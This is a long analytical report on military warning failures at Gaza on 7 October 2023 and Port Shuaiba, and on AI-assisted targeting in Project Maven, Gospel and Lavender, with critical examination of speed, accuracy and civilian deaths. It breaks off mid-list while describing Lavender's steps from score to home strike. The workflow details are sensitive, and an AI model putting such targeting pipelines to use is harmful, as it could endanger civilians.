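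Starting on the evening of 5 October, Hamas fighters activated 45 SIM cards. At 3:03 a.m. on 7 October, Shin Bet warned Israel's security agencies that the activations, together with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity", Michigan Public (2025) reported. Shin Bet's agents discounted the number because Hamas had activated about as many cards at the same time a year earlier. But Zitun reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and then postponed. The activations that year may therefore have been preparation for an attack.

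Halevi joined a call with Finkelman at 3:30 a.m., according to Ilnai, or 4 a.m., according to The Jerusalem Post. Before the call, he had written himself a note that began "Do not think this is nothing." He was worried about a landing at Zikim Beach and an infiltration through a known tunnel, but the note did not mention a mass invasion. Finkelman told him everyone agreed there was almost no chance of an attack in the coming hours. Halevi approved an extra drone, asked for ground forces at the beach and the tunnel, and told Finkelman to "receive the morning forcefully".

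These orders conflicted with a wish to hide what Israel knew. If Hamas saw troops moving, it might discover that Shin Bet was monitoring the cards, so commanders told their subordinates to avoid anything conspicuous. A senior air force officer who received this instruction by telephone at 3:30 a.m. went back to sleep, and the sirens woke him three hours later. Nobody sent troops to the tunnel. Finkelman learned that a squad already went to the beach every morning and sent no additional forces. Nineteen people died there that day. Staff officers put off moving an aircraft closer to Gaza until about 8 a.m., 90 minutes after the invasion began.

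Protecting sources was reasonable because Israel had few others inside Hamas, but a source is useful only if someone eventually acts on its information. Israel's Agranat Commission had criticised military intelligence on this point after the 1973 surprise attack. The IDF's investigators concluded that commanders could have raised readiness on 6 October without exposing the cards, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

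Information was also scattered. The head of Unit 8200 first heard about the SIM cards after 3 a.m. The chief of military intelligence was on holiday and did not join Halevi's call, and nobody woke the prime minister or the defence minister. According to Israel Hayom (2025), the Air Force's inquiry found that military intelligence had not told the Air Force about the cards. The IDF's investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert.

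Halevi and Finkelman left the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers unchanged. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was about 70 infiltrators at two places. Hamas attacked at 6:29 a.m., and around 5,000 infiltrators crossed the border and killed more than 1,160 people that day, including 157 of the 671 soldiers.

### Missing information and a settled belief

One IDF inquiry concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That is hard to reconcile with the warnings from V and the border observers. By contrast, Turgeman's panel found that the IDF had plenty of information, and that the final night's intelligence could have led to a clear warning if officers had analysed it properly, according to i24NEWS.

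Some information was missing. In 2021 intelligence officials had cut the number of Unit 8200 staff working on Gaza and stopped collection there at night and on weekends. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. It did not track junior commanders, so it missed orders spreading from dozens of fighters on Friday afternoon to thousands overnight. Such evidence might have shown that this was not an ordinary drill.

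These gaps arose partly because Israeli leaders believed Hamas was deterred. They thought it preferred governing Gaza, with Qatari money and work permits for Gazans, to a war it could not win. Ten days before the attack, the prime minister, the defence minister, Halevi and the head of Shin Bet agreed that Hamas did not want escalation. An agency that believes this has little reason to pay people to listen to Hamas radios on a Friday night, so it collects little evidence that might correct the belief.

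Still, the signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Hamas had activated SIM cards during earlier exercises, and officers received reassuring signs that night as well as worrying ones, so they could reasonably doubt that any single sign meant war. But an attack did not have to be likely to justify waking the soldiers. If the chance had been only 2%, there would have been 49 false alarms for each real attack. Those alarms would have deprived soldiers of sleep and might eventually have revealed that Israel was monitoring the SIM cards, but missing the real attack did far more harm. Finkelman and Halevi mainly discussed whether an attack was coming, when they also needed to ask which precautions were worth taking even if it probably was not.

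### The fence and the claim about technology

Israel had spent $1.5 billion on a six-metre barrier with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Hamas had studied the sensors, and it cut their power or destroyed them as the assault began. The remote guns, which an operator cannot aim without a working camera and data link, did not stop the attackers. Jericho Wall had described drone attacks on this kind of equipment. Hanauer and Connell add that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' notice.

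Confidence in the barrier had also created a false sense of security long before the attack, the IDF found, and led commanders to station fewer troops along the border. Hanauer and Connell cite a count of three battalions there on 7 October, compared with 35 in the West Bank. The IDF's finding is the best evidence that reliance on technology contributed to the disaster, because it connects the equipment to a specific decision that left soldiers outnumbered. The government also gave priority to protecting settlers in the West Bank, which contributed to the shortage.

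There is less evidence about software. Roni Numa, the retired general leading the Jericho Wall inquiry, said at a museum event in 2026 that he was shocked that "very serious people" in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking eavesdroppers. He objected that a machine could turn the sounds into words without understanding what the speakers meant (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*). Speech-to-text software commonly uses machine learning, and it is the only AI-type tool that officials have publicly connected with the failure. Numa did not identify a conversation that the software had missed or garbled, so his remarks support criticism of how some units planned to staff their work but do not show that an AI error let the attack through.

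Technology also produced some of the best warnings. V relied on intercepts, the border observers used cameras, and the SIM cards worked as Shin Bet had designed them to. No published finding blames an AI system for suppressing or misjudging the alerts. Israel's AI targeting programs, Gospel and Lavender, became known for their role in the war that followed.

### The morning at Port Shuaiba

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, members of a US Army Reserve logistics unit were working from Port Shuaiba, a commercial port south of Kuwait City. Commanders had moved them from a nearby base to spread out possible targets. The Army's report on what followed, which is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, reached journalists in December 2026. The Associated Press (AP) account appears in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian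 drone in Kuwait* (2026).

Alarms began at 10 p.m. on the first night, and soldiers went in and out of the bunkers. The third alarm sounded at 7 a.m. on 1 March. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and the soldiers took off their helmets and returned to work. According to an ABC News report carried by KJLH, *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, some of them heard a "unique sound" for about ten seconds. Just before 10:00 a drone came through the roof of the command post and exploded, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens. No radar or other sensor had detected it, and no alarm had sounded.

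Early and later accounts described the drone differently, which affects how much warning was possible. Two days after the strike, *Soldiers Killed in Iran Drone Attack Had No Warning* (Barron, 2026) reported that two US officials had told The Wall Street Journal the drone flew slowly and close to the ground. Army investigators later identified a jet-powered Shahed, a US official told AP in *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, published by Arab News. The port is about 65 miles from Iran, a distance a drone would cover in about 35 minutes at 110 miles an hour or 13 minutes at 300. If the drone flew directly from the nearest part of Iran, a slow one would already have been in the air when the all-clear sounded, but Iran could have launched a fast one afterwards. These speeds are illustrative, and published accounts do not give the launch site.

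### Whether the Army made "every effort"

The Army concluded that "every effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life". In support of this, the report describes layered defences against missiles and drones at US bases in Kuwait. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics for US forces in the region, told investigators that the unit had rehearsed for air attack and had adequate bunkers. He also described barriers of 3.6 to 4.5 metres around the building.

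Other sworn statements in the same report contradict parts of this. One soldier said the bunker had no doors, that troops were still filling sandbags on the day the war began, and that he knew of no air defence at the port. Another said the Army's regional command had told them that counter-drone equipment there "was not a priority". AP had earlier reported that the port's only air cover was a Patriot battery near the base the unit had left, and that it was poorly suited to shooting down drones.

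Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the strike, filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress on 13 November. He alleged that Army leaders had dismissed warnings about thin fortifications and that the post had "no dedicated protection" against attack drones. In an interview quoted in CBS News' *Army whistleblower alleges senior military officials ignored warnings ahead of deadly attack*, he called the strike a tactical failure by the Army, its leaders and himself. His account is more credible because he accepts some responsibility, though his allegations against the generals remain untested. In the same interview, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Army major says he warned leaders about Iran drone threat*, he said officials had discussed sending a counter-drone system a week before the war, but that it never arrived.

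The two sides also disagree about the threat. According to the report, planners chose the port because intelligence suggested that Iran was unlikely to attack it. Ramsbottom and five other soldiers say they had seen US intelligence that listed it as an Iranian target. Both accounts could be true if the assessment changed after the move. Officers told AP that their superiors had increasingly expected an attack. Outsiders cannot check this because the Army blanked out more than 50 pages.

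There is less dispute about how the building was protected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it "fortified", and it was surrounded by tall concrete walls. Those walls can stop a car bomb or rocket fragments, but the command post was in effect a large trailer with no added protection overhead. Even Hinson's description, as AP reports it, includes no protection for the roof. The claim of "every effort" is therefore hard to accept unless it means every effort with the equipment that commanders had chosen to send. The investigation recommended no discipline, but that does not settle the question, because an official told AP that it was not designed to look for wrongdoing.

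### Silence as evidence of safety

When an alarm system stays quiet, an attack is less likely, but how much less depends on what the system can detect. For example, a drone might approach on 10 of every 100 mornings. A radar that detects 90% of drones and never gives a false alarm would sound on nine mornings and stay silent on 91. Only one of those 91 mornings has a drone, so the risk on a quiet morning is about 1%, down from 10%. If the radar detects only 20% of drones, it would stay silent on 98 mornings, eight of which have a drone, so the risk on a quiet morning is still about 8%.

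The all-clear at Port Shuaiba came after a ballistic missile had flown over, according to CBS reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Six US Service Members Killed in Kuwait After Hegseth Allegedly Overrode Warnings* (2026). The announcement may well have been correct about the missile, but soldiers understandably took it to mean that they could work without helmets, which was safe only if the sensors could also detect drones. The alarm system had worked earlier that week, which probably made soldiers more likely to trust it when it was silent.

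Commanders had reason to know that drones could escape detection. In January 2024 a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, US forces probably never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low, and the base had no weapon that could shoot it down.

An enemy can also create quiet deliberately. Hamas had organised violent riots at the Gaza fence on Fridays through the summer of 2023, but on Friday 6 October the border was unusually calm. A duty intelligence officer told investigators there was nothing to write in the daily report. Some commanders left the area for a rest, and others brought their children to the base for the holiday. Quiet is reassuring only if it is less likely before an attack than at other times. An attacker planning a surprise has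 good reason to keep the border calm, so the sudden change might have justified more concern.

### What better detection could have changed

In Israel, better detection would have helped most if it had ruled out the innocent explanations. Hundreds of phones located near the fence as fighters gathered, or intercepted radio orders to cross it, would have been harder to dismiss as a drill than 45 SIM cards. Commanders would probably have responded the same way to more reports of the same ambiguous kind. A faster alert from the fence would have added only minutes to the more than nine hours they already had after the first report of the SIM cards.

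Officials also based the size of their response on the kind of attack they expected. Shin Bet took the signs seriously enough to send a team of about a dozen people to the border, and Hamas fighters killed many of them. The commander of the Gaza Division expected a bomb or an anti-tank missile, so he told his brigades to stay away from the fence that morning. A more convincing alert about a small raid might have led to more steps like these, but they would have done little against thousands of attackers.

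If commanders had believed that a mass invasion was coming, they could have woken the garrison, recalled battalion commanders from leave and moved aircraft south. Hanauer and Connell think that acting on the available warnings would probably have prevented or greatly contained the attack. The IDF's investigators were more cautious, suggesting that an alert might "perhaps at least disrupt" it. Their caution seems justified for an alert in the last few hours, because reinforcements could not all have arrived by 6:29 and some troops had never practised for such an assault. In 2026 the IDF found that the team at the Paga outpost had held no suitable drills, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF probe*. If the IDF had acted on Jericho Wall in 2022, it would have had time to hold them.

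At Port Shuaiba, detection could have made a more immediate difference. Soldiers there had taken shelter when earlier alarms sounded, so they would probably have done so again. With a minute or two of warning, many could have reached a bunker, and the drone might have hit an empty or nearly empty command post. Nobody would have had to change their beliefs about Iran, but the soldiers would have needed a sensor that could pick out a drone near a working port without raising so many false alarms that work became impossible. Neither the Army's published findings nor the soldiers' accounts mention an AI system that missed the drone or issued the all-clear, though the redactions leave room for doubt.

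An alarm would not have stopped the drone. The port needed a weapon that could, and soldiers who could not reach a bunker needed a stronger roof. In January 2026, weeks before the strike, the Defense Department had published guidance on protecting bases from drones that get past air defences. It recommended netting to catch drones or set them off early, and hardened overhead cover, neither of which depends on anyone seeing the drone coming.

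## Project Maven: how the US system finds targets and how operators use it

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than its analysts could watch. According to Lawfare's review of *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, the Pentagon approved the project after seeing a model that put a white dot on a chosen kind of object in drone footage. Google left in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir became the main industry partner. From late 2020, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps worked with software companies to develop the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the system would become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the defence budget.

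"Maven" can refer to a Pentagon program or to its software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the name for the whole program, including the AI models that detect objects. The Maven Smart System is the software that shows users those detections alongside other data, and even a clear, well-designed display can show a wrong detection.

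Manson interviewed many of the people who built Maven, and most public accounts of it draw on her work, so two accounts that agree may both rely on the same interview.

### From sensor data to a strike order

The Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Sources for targeting can include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts used to consult several unconnected systems, and sometimes paper printouts from terminals in different places.

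Computer-vision models search the pictures and video for objects. When a model finds a possible target in live video, the user sees a yellow box around it. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a version for satellite images. After a satellite passes over, models search its pictures for objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The detections appear on a map layer that the whole staff can see at once. Officers can use them to choose areas to watch or to test what they suspect about the enemy. Sharing the layer saves time, but two officers who agree about a target may both be relying on the same detection.

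Intelligence analysts review the images the software highlights, and users can confirm or correct its labels. Someone then selects a detection as a possible target. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, operators click to approve or reject targets in a part of the software called Target Workbench, where they also rank targets by priority and send orders to weapons.

Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show a user comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

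The request also has to pass through the chain of command. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended a development exercise in June 2023. She reports that the software carries each request from the analyst to the person choosing targets, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts who assess the damage. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

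Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Copying by hand is slow and introduces mistakes, so joining the systems should prevent some errors. But it may also remove chances to catch errors, since each hand-over gave another person a reason to look at the target. The public demonstrations show where a user clicks, but not how much evidence a tired officer examines before clicking in a war.

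### What language models add

Maven's first models worked on images. Maven later added large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the Maven Smart System. Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions up to the time of the CSIS guide, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 made its future in Maven uncertain.

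Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described to Manson two uses for language models. A model can help an analyst interpret what an adversary intends and develop possible responses. It can also search thousands of detections from the image models for patterns over time. An analyst might ask, for example, whether launchers keep returning to the same stretch of road.

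Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list several tools. One lets users ask questions about documents they upload, and another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. A third lets staff build functions that use a language model, without having to write any code. Language models also help with the notoriously slow paperwork for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

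Palantir's public demonstrations show roughly what a user sees. In one from 2023, an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and carries parts of the plan forward in the same window. It showed capabilities Palantir was planning, so it is weak evidence of what officers could do then. In March 2026, Palantir described an assistant that receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps.

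A language model that summarises detections does not correct them. If an image model often mistakes lorries beside a market for missile launchers, a language model searching for patterns could report repeated launcher activity there, as fluently as if the detections were correct. Someone who read only the summary would not see the pictures that exposed the mistake.

CSIS also says the military might be using Claude to write or test Maven's software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has praised the model's coding, but officials have not said publicly whether they use it for this.

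### How fast Maven works

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the oldest speed comparison, which comes from the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020. Soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on an Army base. The system passed the target data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. In a conversation with GZERO Media (2026), Manson gave a later comparison that covers the effect of language models.

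| Reported figure | What it counts | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 743 minutes, later under one minute | Time to pass a target digitally to a weapon | Army exercises, 2020 and by August 2024 | Army Times |
| About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff of a targeting cell | Army exercises, compared with the 2003 invasion of Iraq | Probasco |
| About 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets processed before and after the addition of language models | The Maven Smart System in general | GZERO Media |
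| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | A goal of Army leaders | Probasco |

These all measure how much work the system and its users get through, not the share of targets that were correct.

The staffing comparison is impressive but narrow. Probasco reports that, in exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets and involved no civilians who could be mistaken for soldiers. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. Developers can do well on that measure by reducing time and staff, even if they don't reduce mistakes.

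The daily figures probably come from one estimate. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. Hvylya gives the starting point as 100 targets a day. Multiplying 100 by ten and then by five gives exactly 1,000 and 5,000. GZERO Media places the gain in finding and locating targets, before anyone authorises a strike, so a "processed" target has not necessarily been struck.

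Gadget Review's *Pentagon Locks in Palantir's AI as Core Military Infrastructure* wrongly states that Maven generates up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, called 1,000 decisions an hour a "new vision" that Army leaders were trying to meet. Army Times likewise calls it the ultimate goal. These decisions include dismissing a target, so the number was never a forecast of 1,000 strikes. Even 5,000 targets a day would average only about 208 an hour.

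If a unit with 20 reviewers reached 1,000 decisions an hour, the formula for review time given earlier would leave 72 seconds for each decision. This is only an illustration, because the 20-person cell comes from exercises, the hourly rate is a goal, and some of the 20 would have other jobs to do.

The number of Maven users is a poor guide to how many people are available to check targets, because many users may never review one. Central Command had about 13,000 accounts in 2024, but only about 2,500 belonged to regular users, according to Breaking Defense (2024). CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users across the military and its allies in 2026, by projecting forward Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

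### How often Maven is right

Accuracy figures are scarcer and older. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad conditions. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* gives a similarly low figure for deserts such as those in western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the ground looks. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also make identification harder.

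Manson's book traces the weakness back to the start of Project Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Little can be inferred about today's models from those early results. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer rate of correct identifications.

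The 60% could be the share of real targets that Maven finds, which would mean it misses four in ten, or the share of its alerts that are correct (its positive predictive value), which would mean four in ten are wrong. If 60% of the objects Maven puts forward are correct, 400 would be wrong at 1,000 a day and 2,000 at 5,000 a day. Reviewers who caught 95% of the errors would let 20 through at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one. To keep the number at 20, they would have to catch 99%, and without more staff they would have a fifth of the time for each object. The real numbers surely differ, since the accuracy figure predates the 5,000 and the two may not count the same things. But whenever throughput rises, either detections must become more accurate or checking must improve to keep the number of errors from growing.

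Human analysts who are right 84% of the time are still wrong in about one case in six, so rejecting the software would not eliminate mistakes. A person and a model also will not catch each other's errors when both fail for the same reason, such as snow hiding the shape of a vehicle.

During the development of the Maven Smart System, according to Probasco, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The exercises suited such fixes because developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback and could talk to the soldiers directly. In a war, the weather can change within hours, and an operator who has never seen the model fail in fog may not think to doubt it.

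### What operators report, and the case for speed

The first operators to try Maven in the field, special operations troops in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. By 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, was calling Maven "exceptionally critical to our function", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Both views may have been justified, since the early models were often wrong and the later system did much more than detect objects.

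Manson told GZERO Media that the work leading up to a commander's decision now moves so fast that it is becoming harder to verify or cross-check. She described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first. In Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, a targeting officer described agreeing with the algorithm as "accept, accept, accept".

The quotation is better evidence of the pace of the work than of its quality. It may describe automation bias, but an officer whose software was nearly always right would click the same way and be justified. To find out which was the case, someone would have to insert known errors among the suggestions and count how many he accepted. It would also matter whether he was the first person to check each target or the last of several.

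The military justifies that pace partly by the danger of delay. Brigadier General John Cogbill, Central Command's deputy director of operations, told Manson that "shortening kill chains is universally good". A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a staff that needs hours to act on a sighting will hit an empty field while the launcher threatens troops elsewhere. According to Manson in Breaking Defense (2026), supporters also claim that AI will make decisions more precise and so reduce civilian and friendly-fire casualties. Palantir makes a similar claim about protecting civilians.

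"Universally" is an overstatement. A shorter chain helps when the target is right, but it also leaves people less time to catch a wrong one.

A better argument is that the software gives analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent assembling data, analysts would have about four hours.

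How much thought each target then gets depends on how many more targets the analyst has to handle. With ten times as many, each would get about 1.7 times as much thought as before. With 50 times as many, the increase that the NGA official's two factors imply, each would get a third as much as before. Cukor's percentages were a rough impression, and the halving is an assumption. CSIS states that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That could be true of a unit that spends the saved time on checking, but the speed figures are not evidence of it.

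### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs what followed from Manson's book and Barakat's interviews with the US broadcaster NPR. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

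Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but has never released the results.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle close to a raid in progress. If the men were the civilians Barakat described, the mistake was in judging why the vehicle was there. A computer-vision model that finds vehicles does not establish whether the people inside are fighters coming to Baghdadi's aid or labourers.

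A more sensitive detector can therefore increase civilian harm even when its detections are correct. If nobody had noticed the vehicle, the men might have driven home. Instead, the commander learned of an unexplained vehicle near his troops, probably with little time to investigate, and a warning to look at something can easily become a reason to shoot at it. But if the vehicle had carried armed reinforcements, the same detection might have saved American lives, so switching off the detector would not clearly have been better. The commander needed a way to find out more about the vehicle, or to stop it without destroying it.

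Several parts of the story remain uncertain. The claim that Maven found the vehicle comes from Manson's book, published seven years after the raid. Shabibi does not establish how long the crews watched the vehicle after the alert or what they could see. It is also unclear how much difference Maven made, because Shabibi does not establish whether the crews would have spotted the vehicle themselves a few seconds later.

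### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

One strike is not enough to tell whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi's investigation, published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, examines that question in Somalia. Airwars, a monitoring group, has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Its first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

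The method simply compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers of strikes and deaths, from which the deaths per 100 strikes can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

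Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

The change in the rate could also be due to chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If every strike had the same independent risk of harming civilians, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The number of deaths varies even more than the number of harmful strikes, because one strike on a badly chosen target can kill a whole family.

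The counts depend on how monitors treat uncertain reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archive of its earlier findings, grades a report as "Fair" if at least two credible sources support it and US action was likely or confirmed, and as "Weak" if it rests on a single source. The archive's minimum count of deaths graded Fair or confirmed by US forces is 91. The study's two periods total 104, so the study probably included some reports with weaker support, unless Airwars has since revised its records. More journalists and researchers may also have investigated strikes in the later period, which would raise the recorded total even if nothing else had changed.

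Official figures are not a reliable alternative. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, US Africa Command still maintained in March 2019 that its air strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians. Amnesty International had just found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes in one region.

Blaming Maven is difficult mainly because the United States changed its rules for strikes in the same year. About three months into his first term, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The designation loosened those rules and let Africa Command attack anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not the person threatened the United States. Fewer agencies had to review an attack, and officers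 lower in the chain of command could approve it. The military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the danger to civilians.

They also make the comparison less clear, because Trump's designation came about eight months before Maven arrived, and those months count as "before" even though the looser rules already applied. Monthly figures would help separate the two effects. If strikes and deaths had already climbed by the autumn of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. A jump that began only after December would point more towards Maven, though not conclusively.

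It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven. If they disconnected the software, as Lawfare reports, it cannot have influenced strikes while it was off. Shabibi's dates mark when Maven arrived, not when crews began to rely on it.

A strike in the later period shows how human error could kill civilians under the new rules. On 1 April 2018, a US drone attack on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) recounts how members of a special operations task force watched live video of everyone who got into the truck and recorded each adult male. They mistook the woman and child for one man. The Pentagon's inquiry found that some of the personnel were inexperienced, but also that they had followed standard procedures. Supporters of Maven could fairly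 say that reliable software would help with this kind of mistake, though the early models were far from reliable.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but acknowledges other factors and does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the rise. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that early Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. But the comparison cannot rule that claim out, because strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more people without the software. Maven could also have worked as intended and contributed to the deaths, by helping crews find more targets under rules that allowed more strikes.

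A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. Only the military could supply the records, and it may not have them. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Around the time of the strike, Moore said that Central Command was using computer vision to find possible threats. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about AI's part in the strike, a US spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Operators click to approve each target, so the system should be able to record which targets began as an AI detection and who checked them.

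## Gospel and Lavender: Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

More is publicly known about how officers checked the output of two Israeli systems in Gaza, because some of the officers described their work to journalists. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender, according to the officers, scores people on how likely they are to be militants. The IDF confirms that it uses both tools but denies having any AI system that identifies militants.

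Most of the detailed claims come from two joint investigations by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) described the Gospel and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of Abraham's investigation.

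### Buildings and people

The IDF first used the Gospel in an operation in May 2021. The software combines data from separate databases and suggests physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. According to +972 Magazine's sources, these include the homes of suspected militants, so striking a suggested building can also be a way to kill a person. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day. He was counting targets that staff had prepared, not strikes.

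Strikes increased too. Israel attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days in 2021, or about 136 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, it attacked 15,000, or about 429 a day.

Lavender reportedly uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. It learns what known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, have in common, then looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Reported examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

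Those examples come from a 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, and the book does not mention Lavender. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch also cautioned that Lavender's precise inputs were not fully accessible. If Lavender uses such signs, they would have become weaker evidence once the bombing started, because displaced civilians also move house and borrow phones.

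The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who co-wrote a June 2026 paper on Lavender, says the system uses positive-unlabeled learning (interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026). This method trains a model on known members of a group and on many people whose status is unknown. It suits intelligence agencies because they rarely have lists of confirmed civilians, but without such lists they cannot easily measure how often the model wrongly marks a civilian as a member of the group.

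### From a score to a strike

The officers said that in earlier wars, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of each commander's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. Staff could not do this work by hand for tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israel had never tracked.

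About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had marked. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the officers described these steps:

1. The army sets a minimum score, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.
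2. An officer checks that the person is male, often by listening to his voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice suggests a mistake.
3. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alert a targeting officer when the person enters his family home.
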